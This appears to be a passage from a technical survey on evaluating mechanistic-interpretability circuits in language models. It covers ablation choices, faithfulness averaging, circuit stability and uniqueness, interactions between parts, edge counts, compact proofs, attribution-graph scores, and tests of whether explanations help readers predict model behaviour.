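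A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, the circuit scores 75% and 200%. Averaging these percentages gives 138%, but dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 89%. Wang and colleagues used the second method, which gives lower scores for their circuit. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

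Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced the most extreme scores to small denominators. They measured unfaithfulness, |1 − F|, where F is faithfulness and an unfaithfulness of 0 is best. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but a larger circuit reached about 80. If the model's output changes by 0.001 between the original and counterfactual inputs and the circuit's changes by 0.081, unfaithfulness is 80, although the raw gap between the two changes is only 0.08. Across prompts, the worst unfaithfulness scores tended to occur where the model's output barely changed, and the raw gaps there tended to be small. Reporting the raw gap next to unfaithfulness separates these cases from real failures.

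Sometimes two ablations give different results because they test different claims. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct mechanism was known. One of its connections carries only information about each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing this information with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task. Three search methods had seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

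The disagreement can be large in ordinary models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to find indirect-object circuits in six models with one method, as reported in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The table shows four of these models. The researchers either patched everything outside the circuit from the counterfactual input or set it to zero. Overlap is the intersection over union of two circuits' parts, averaged over circuits from three samples of prompts.

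| Model | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Score relative to random circuits | Overlap between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1× | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2× | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2× | 0.81 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 0.88 |

The Gemma circuit barely beats a random circuit of the same size, even though all four circuits look equally good when judged by patching alone. The circuits are also large, which makes some scores easier to reach. The Llama circuit keeps 371 of the model's 528 parts, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

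In another test, Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a small Qwen model. With patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. With zero ablation, it scored −2.61, meaning that the isolated circuit favored compliance with harmful requests more strongly than the full model did with harmless ones. Reporting negative scores as 0 would have hidden this reversal.

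### Whole parts or only the discovered edges

Some search methods select connections, but researchers often test the result by keeping every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much this helps. They tested five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with D. The edge-removal search, ACDC, found 75 circuits, three for each of five sets of prompts in each model.

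They then tested only the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts. Accuracy with these edges alone ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same parts raised it to between 0.51 and 0.99. The gain was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so almost all of the largest model's apparent success came from edges outside the circuit. A claim about particular edges therefore needs a test that keeps only those edges.

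### New samples and new wording

A circuit is also an estimate from a sample of prompts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers seldom report how uncertain that estimate is.

The copying study used five sets of prompts. Four drew their words from different frequency bands in the models' training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. In the largest model, the overlap between two circuits was 0.385 when they came from the same band and 0.366 when they came from different bands, a small but statistically reliable difference. Circuits for rare words were also larger and reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. A researcher could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

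Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the edges unique to one set of prompts to the shared edges. In the largest model, the unique edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own prompts and by 0.733 on the other sets, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Edges that did something specific to one set of prompts should have helped much less on the others. The difference of 0.023 was statistically significant with resample ablation but not with mean ablation. It also disappeared with zero ablation, but that method damaged the larger models so badly that the comparison means little for them.

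Circuits from different samples of the same band were interchangeable too. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The models used different parts for copying and recall, and the tests detected this. The study covers one copying task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. Its tests would miss differences between positions in the text or between features inside a part.

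Better rankings can reduce the variation between samples. CEAP, the method of Wu and colleagues, changes EAP-IG by weighting the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the activation after k of K steps and gₖ is the gradient there. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when its gradient is 5, and rises to 10 in the second, when its gradient is 1. It contributes 10 to the output. CEAP gives 10, but EAP-IG gives 30 because it counts a gradient from a step in which the activation did not move. On several models and tasks, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

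Changes in wording are harder to deal with. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every phrasing. The copying study shows that low overlap alone does not establish different mechanisms, but Wu and colleagues also have stronger evidence from a failed transfer. When they took a circuit from one sentence and patched it in another to encourage plural verbs, the model favoured singular ones instead. Together, the studies suggest that researchers should compare circuits by testing each on the other's prompts, because low overlap can exaggerate how much they differ.

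### Removing two parts together

One reason several circuits can fit the same behaviour is that parts interact. The interaction between two parts is the cost of removing both, minus the cost of removing each one alone:

interaction = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

The table applies this to the toy layer on an image of a cat, where neurons A and B both output 1. Cost is how far the output falls when a neuron is set to 0. The last column gives the result of setting both neurons to 0 and then restoring only A.

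| Output unit | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Gain from restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, A + B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

In the first row, the output needs both neurons. Each appears responsible for the whole output, so adding their effects counts the same damage twice and overstates the pair's importance. In the last row, either neuron is enough, so both appear useless when measured singly, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

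GPT-2's name movers and their backups fit the pattern in the last row. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all eleven heads together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 0.67. For eleven random heads, the two figures were about equal.

A negative value shows that the damage from the two parts overlaps, which doesn't necessarily mean they are redundant. Overlap also happens when one part feeds into another, and in the toy network the value is negative when both neurons are necessary and positive when they can replace each other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same formula to attention heads and MLP parts in medical language models, and interprets a negative value as redundancy. In the model with the clearest result, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A report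 should give both separate effects and the joint effect, because the sign alone does not identify how the parts are arranged.

The table's last column shows why it matters whether a test removes or restores parts. Removing parts one at a time misses A and B in the last row, and restoring them one at a time misses them in the first. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the rows as AND, adder and OR gates and proves the general result. It also proves that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit needs every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, which can be any of them. In the last row, A alone and B alone are both perfectly faithful circuits. A network with ten separate two-input OR gates would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and equally faithful circuits.

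### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a group of neurons by removing the group and showing that the model's answer changes. In a Goodfire example, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much such a result establishes, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 (2¹²) subsets, so Yavuz could test every one.

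In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons whose removal did the most damage, including some that ranked highly only on an estimate of their effect. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The chosen neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to reworded questions and to ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a group for recalling capitals.

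But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model depends on, and there was no sign that it had also removed information about a particular city.

A fourth neuron in the toy network could show the same pattern. Suppose neuron D outputs 1 on every image and the output unit computes ReLU(A + B − D). Setting D to zero makes the network misclassify cars and dogs as cats, so D passes a comparison with random neurons. Replacing D's value with its value on any other image changes nothing, because D carries no information about the image.

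The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 of these and kept those that each model could answer with a clear margin. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The subset columns cover only the questions where setting all 12 neurons this way made the model prefer the intermediate answer.

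| Model | Answer began with the intermediate name | Same test with random neurons | Smallest subset that changed the preference | Questions with two separate subsets that each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4, but on only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. When the margin is small, many different small changes are enough to change the preference, so a group can look replaceable because of the small margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing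 some of the results, so this pattern needs further testing.

These groups were more specific than the group for capitals. Intervening on them lowered the margin by a median of 152% to 189% on their own question, depending on the model, and by only 9% to 18% on other questions. However, giving the neurons activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin on their own question by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

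The neurons' effects were roughly additive, but a subset's combined effect was about 20% smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted clearly. However, Yavuz selected neurons mainly by their individual effects, so the search would tend to miss neurons that matter only in combination, like A and B in the last row of the toy table.

The experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz intervened only at the last position in the prompt and compared each group with only one random group. The numerical precision of the second experiment could hide small interactions. Testing every subset of the 12 chosen neurons shows that parts of a group can replace one another, but it cannot rule out other sufficient groups among the model's remaining neurons.

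### How many explanations can fit

In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched the network exhaustively and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error.

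On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. A search in the other direction started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even though the test required the network to respond to interventions as the algorithm predicted.

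Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a part that does nothing, and a completeness test would reject those that leave out a working backup. But choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of interpretations found also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope that models that have to use the same neurons for many tasks will have fewer interpretations.

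Larger networks also have alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two sets of connections in a language model that each identify indirect objects with perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%.

Whether a circuit's uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. One working circuit may be enough to predict or steer a behaviour, but removing a dangerous ability, or showing that it is gone, requires knowing about any other circuits that can produce it.

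Circuits made of different parts can also carry out the same mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one: that a part affects the behaviour, that it performs a particular operation, and that the parts depend on one another in a particular way. An ablation supports the first claim. The second requires a prediction about which later quantities should change and which should not. The third requires several interventions whose results would differ depending on how the parts are arranged.

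Their example of the third comes from mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Only the two results together show that each half can maintain the plan and restore the other.

### A minimum set of controls

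CircuitKIT combines six checks: patching, ablation, stability across samples, robustness to changes in the prompts, comparison with random circuits, and transfer to a related task. Robustness is the circuit's score on altered prompts divided by its original score. Transfer is the circuit's faithfulness on the new task divided by its faithfulness on the old one. An optional seventh check repeats the search for a circuit several times and measures whether interventions based on the resulting circuits have consistent effects.

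The studies above add tests of edges, interactions and content. Testing every subset is practical for 12 neurons but not for a circuit of 200, which has about 10⁶⁰ subsets. The strength of a uniqueness claim is therefore limited by how thoroughly researchers have searched for alternatives. The table lists a minimum set of controls for a circuit claim.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeat the score with a second kind of ablation | A result that depends on one replacement value |
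| Keep only the claimed connections | Credit for connections outside the circuit |
| Compare with many random circuits of the same size in the same layers | A score that any circuit of that size would reach |
| Replace activations with values from other inputs of the same kind | A constant that every input needs, mistaken for information about this input |
| Repeat the search on new samples and test each circuit on the others' data | Chance selections, and different edges mistaken for different mechanisms |
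| Repeat the test with reworded prompts | A circuit for one template, mistaken for a circuit for the task |
| Remove parts together and search for a second circuit among the rest | Hidden backups, and a claim of uniqueness based on one search |
| Report raw differences and the model's original margin for each prompt | Failures hidden by averages, ratios inflated by tiny denominators, and answers that were easy to change |

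## Measuring whether a circuit can be understood

The whole network is always a perfectly faithful and complete circuit, but calling it the circuit explains nothing. Evaluating a circuit therefore requires a second score, besides faithfulness, that gets worse as the circuit becomes harder to follow. To measure this, researchers have counted a circuit's connections, measured the length of an explanation, calculated how much of the computation passes through identified parts, and tested whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the network will do.

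### Counting connections

The simplest measure is the number of connections a circuit needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this as their main measure of interpretability in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

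For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes to keep and froze the rest at their average activation. The nodes were neurons, attention channels, and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream. The algorithm searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or about an 86% probability on the right answer. An edge is a nonzero weight between two remaining nodes. The score is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks, so two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would give a score of 100.

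The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on the training text. Part of the difference arises because the score counts edges. In a dense model, connecting ten nodes to ten others takes 100 edges. If training has set nine tenths of the weights to zero, only about ten edges remain. Having fewer connections to explain does make a circuit easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that the nodes themselves are easy to understand.

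Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. Circuits for more complex tasks still contained nodes that did several jobs.

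Edge counts also depend on the units. When Arora and colleagues changed the units, their circuits for the same model shrank about 100-fold. An edge between two whole MLP layers can stand for millions of weights, so a circuit with 1,000 such edges may be harder to understand than one with 10,000 edges between neurons. The search may also miss a smaller circuit, so its edge count is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one. Two edge counts are comparable only if they come from the same kind of unit, ablation and search.

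### How faithful the circuit has to be

Even then, which model looks simpler can depend on the level of faithfulness a researcher requires. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens, one normally and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm shifted the token embeddings to make prediction harder, and the model learned to predict well anyway. Both models could still identify indirect objects more than 99% of the time.

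The adversarially trained model was simpler by the usual measures of representation. An SAE reconstructed its activations slightly better, and 26% fewer latents were active at the relevant positions in the task. Elimadi then ranked the edges between attention heads and MLP layers with EAP-IG and recorded the smallest tested circuit that reached each level of faithfulness. Elimadi checked the results on a second pair of models trained on different text.

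| Training text | Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Standard | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| OpenWebText | Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| FineWeb | Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| FineWeb | Adversarial | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model has the smaller circuit at 70% faithfulness, the two models tie at 80% and 85%, and the adversarially trained model has a much smaller circuit at 90% and 95%. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. The standard model's advantage at 70% is not robust, since the two circuits are only one step apart on a grid where each size is roughly double the last, and the order reverses in the FineWeb pair. The adversarially trained model's advantage at high faithfulness is more reliable because it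 appeared in both pairs and in all six adversarially trained versions of the main model, though only on one task that all the models do equally well.

At 95% faithfulness, the standard model's circuit contains about half of the graph's 32,491 edges, so it barely narrows down which edges matter. Yet the standard model scores better on the area under the faithfulness curve, 0.87 to 0.60. A report should give edge counts at several faithfulness levels, because which model looks better could depend on the choice of a single threshold or an average over the curve.

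### The length of an explanation

Description length measures the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. Choosing 1,000 edges from Elimadi's graph takes about 6,400 bits, and choosing 16,000 takes about 32,500. But choosing all 32,491 takes no bits, because there is only one way to choose everything. A useful measure must therefore also include what each part does and what the explanation gets wrong:

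total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The best explanation has the smallest total. If the explanation is the whole of GPT-2 small, the first term includes its 124 million weights, which take up about two billion bits at 16 bits each. A vague explanation is much shorter but needs many corrections.

The length of an explanation depends on the language it uses. "Name mover" is enough for a reader who knows the term, but explaining it to anyone else takes a paragraph. Compact proofs avoid this problem by turning the explanation into a computation and counting its steps.

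Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the idea to 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. Each model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It does this by attending much more strongly to larger numbers and copying what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. They estimated a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in that calculation.

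| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to skip more cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Running every input requires no understanding. Separating the paths reduces the problem to inputs with at most three different numbers. This halves the length of the proof 22 times and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, or about 0.2 points per halving. The shortest proof halves the length only four more times and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25.1 points, or 6.3 points per halving. If a researcher is willing to give up one point of guaranteed accuracy to halve the length, the proof that separates the paths is best. Running every input is best only if they would give up less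 than 0.2 points per halving, and the shortest proof only if they would give up more than 6.3.

Unlike ordinary ablation, a proof must in effect give each part the explanation leaves out the value that does most harm. An inaccurate explanation therefore lowers the guarantee. One group of proofs treats the model's attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was higher for models that fit this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a test of accuracy and simplicity together.

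Bounding the worst case can also make a good explanation look useless. Suppose ten parts each add an unexplained error between −0.1 and 0.1. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over that range, their sum is typically about 0.18, but a proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in several matrices could combine this way to give a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which left a guarantee close to zero. They suspect that larger networks have many errors that cancel out for reasons that can't be stated briefly. A proof of two million operations is also short for a computer but not for a person, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into these models.

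Parameter decomposition applies the idea of description length to the weights. It writes the network's full set of weights as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and looks for components such that a few are enough to reproduce the output on any one input. VPD, mentioned earlier, belongs to this family, as do APD and SPD, which Gao and colleagues describe as splitting weights into simple components. With 10,000 components, naming the 20 that matter on an input takes about 270 bits.

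Counting active components is not enough, because a decomposition that treats the whole network as one component would always have a count of one. These methods therefore also have to keep each component simple, for example by limiting the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. Even when few components are active and each is simple, a component can still do something that nobody can describe.

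### The share that passes through identified parts

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active transcoder features, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Including the error nodes makes the graph's output match the model's exactly on that prompt. Because this faithfulness is guaranteed by construction, it is more useful to measure how much of the computation depends on the error nodes.

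To answer it, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. I is the identity matrix. Two scores follow, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. Graph completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with removing a circuit, and the best score is 1.

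Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and errors account for the other 60%. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, graph completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or 0.67. Graph completeness gives partial credit for a path that starts at an error node but reaches the output through a feature.

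The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a graph completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. In their comparison of path lengths, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If each step keeps about four fifths of the influence, paths of these lengths would keep about 60% and 40% of it.

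These graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The researchers publish even simpler diagrams, which they do not score because these omit necessary but uninteresting parts.

A low score is a useful warning that the graph may not explain the model's behavior. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose *circuit-tracer* software builds these graphs for public models, also warn that heavy flow from error nodes can hide important mechanisms.

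A high score is less informative, partly because it counts every feature, whether or not anyone has understood it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses stricter versions that count only the features its procedure has sorted into groups. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show why the model attended to that word.

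Finally, the transcoder may get the right result through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the graph's version of the model and to the real one. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The replacement score cannot measure these differences because it is calculated from the graph alone.

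### Testing a reader's predictions

All of these scores leave out the person who is supposed to understand the circuit. A more direct test gives someone an explanation and measures how much better they predict the network:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses this formula with AI readers. *ConSim* (2025) describes a procedure for human or AI readers. The reader first gets a description of the task and perhaps a general explanation of the model, then studies examples with the model's answers, and finally predicts the model's answers to new inputs. The new inputs come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the model's answer.

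The choice of questions determines whether a test can distinguish someone who understands the circuit from someone who knows only the task. Someone who knows only that the toy network detects cats will predict its output correctly on all four kinds of image. But if an image shows a car and a dog side by side, and each neuron responds to either object as before, then A and B both output 1, so ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 and the network wrongly detects a cat. A reader who knows the circuit can predict this mistake, but one who knows only the task would probably get it wrong. Questions about interventions also distinguish the two readers. Setting B to 1 on an image of a car makes the network detect a cat, while setting C to 1 doesn't change the output.

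Such tests are easier to run with AI readers than with people, but AI readers may ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test questions wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, readers given only the task and the category names, without an explanation, scored above 70%, so they must have predicted more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations usually raised scores only a little. They helped most where categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

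Hiding the category names also meant that an explanation could score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only stated which category each anonymous label stood for, and it beat every real method. They recommend including this baseline, using several AI readers, and testing more of the model's errors. They studied explanations based on important words, concepts and written reasons, not circuits, but a circuit diagram with a node called "say Austin" could reveal an answer in the same way.

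Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict which inputs would make a model fail. The model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes made the model fail, and dilution also made dense models of similar ability fail. But the people who made the predictions had spent a day studying the circuit, and nobody tried the same task without it. Wang and colleagues' prediction about repeated names in GPT-2 also lacks this comparison.

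AI agents can write explanations of circuits as well as use them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The agents formed a hypothesis about each part, ran experiments on it and revised the hypothesis if it failed. The best agent chose the right one of five roles for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best score for describing the whole task was 83%. Written descriptions of individual parts were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Most failures came from experiments that were badly planned or did not run.

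A reader might also learn to predict interventions from examples alone. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict the results of patching. Without seeing any circuit, they did better than versions that lacked this training. The control reader in a circuit study should therefore get the same examples and as much practice as the reader who sees the circuit. Testing the same reader before and after an explanation, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does with people and AI judges, removes differences between readers but not the effect of practice.

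A study that compares readers given a circuit with readers given only examples should also give a third group a plausible but wrong circuit. Suppose readers with the real circuit answer 78% of questions correctly, those with only examples 70%, and those with the wrong circuit 74%. The real circuit improves on examples alone by 8 points, but only 4 of those points depend on the circuit being right. The other 4 may come from spending longer on the task or from hints in the labels.

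### Keeping one score from hiding another

A circuit needs clear parts, simple connections and high faithfulness, but improving any one of these can worsen the others. Adding edges raises faithfulness but makes the connections more complex. Splitting a vague part into ten precise ones also adds connections. Merging the ten under one label makes the diagram simple again but may hide what each of them does. Gao and colleagues sometimes merged nodes that looked redundant, and warn that this can conceal superposition.

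A single average would reward such exchanges. A better method is to set minimum levels for two of the qualities and compare circuits on the third. For example, a researcher could require 90% faithfulness and descriptions that pass a test on new data, and then count edges. Elimadi's results suggest repeating the comparison at several levels of faithfulness.

The readability of each part should also be weighted by its share of the circuit's effect. Suppose a circuit has ten parts. Nine have a description score of 0.9, and each accounts for 2% of the effect. The tenth scores 0.1 and accounts for the other 82%. The plain average is 0.82, but the weighted average is 0.24. Such a gap is realistic, since Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant SAE latents were harder to interpret than the rest. The weights should come from interventions that account for backup components.

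Faithfulness does not test a circuit's connections, so they need a separate score, such as the causality measure used for vision transformers. In *Circuit Tracing*, the claimed influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This supports the claimed connections in general, but many individual ones could still be wrong.

### From one circuit to a whole network

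Scores for single circuits do not add up to a score for a network, partly because circuits share parts. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think they could understand this circuit without looking at a particular task. The components they describe in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and others they left out have 1,217 more. Someone who understands what a component with many connections does in one task may know very little about what it does elsewhere.

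*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have a meaning. In weight-sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had one, far more than in dense models. Weights of zero need no explanation, so most of such a network could in principle be explained. But the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

Researchers also tend to study behaviour that looks simple, so an average over their circuits is likely to overstate how much of the network can be understood. Sampling prompts at random gives a fairer estimate. If a researcher samples 1,000 prompts and finds circuits that meet every minimum for 50 of them, coverage is 5%, however good the 50 circuits are. Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% is an informal guess at a similar quantity.

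Some measurements already cover more than one task. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a subgraph of a given size can approximate a model's full output. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of a small model with their largest transcoder. On prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, the replacement model gave the same top prediction half the time. This test is demanding because errors accumulate from layer to layer, but it keeps the original attention heads and does not require anyone to understand the millions of features involved.

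Weight-sparse models, which are trained to be simpler, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. In two early tests, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model and translating the change moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, rather than a whole frontier model. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even the smallest faithful circuit would be too large to understand.
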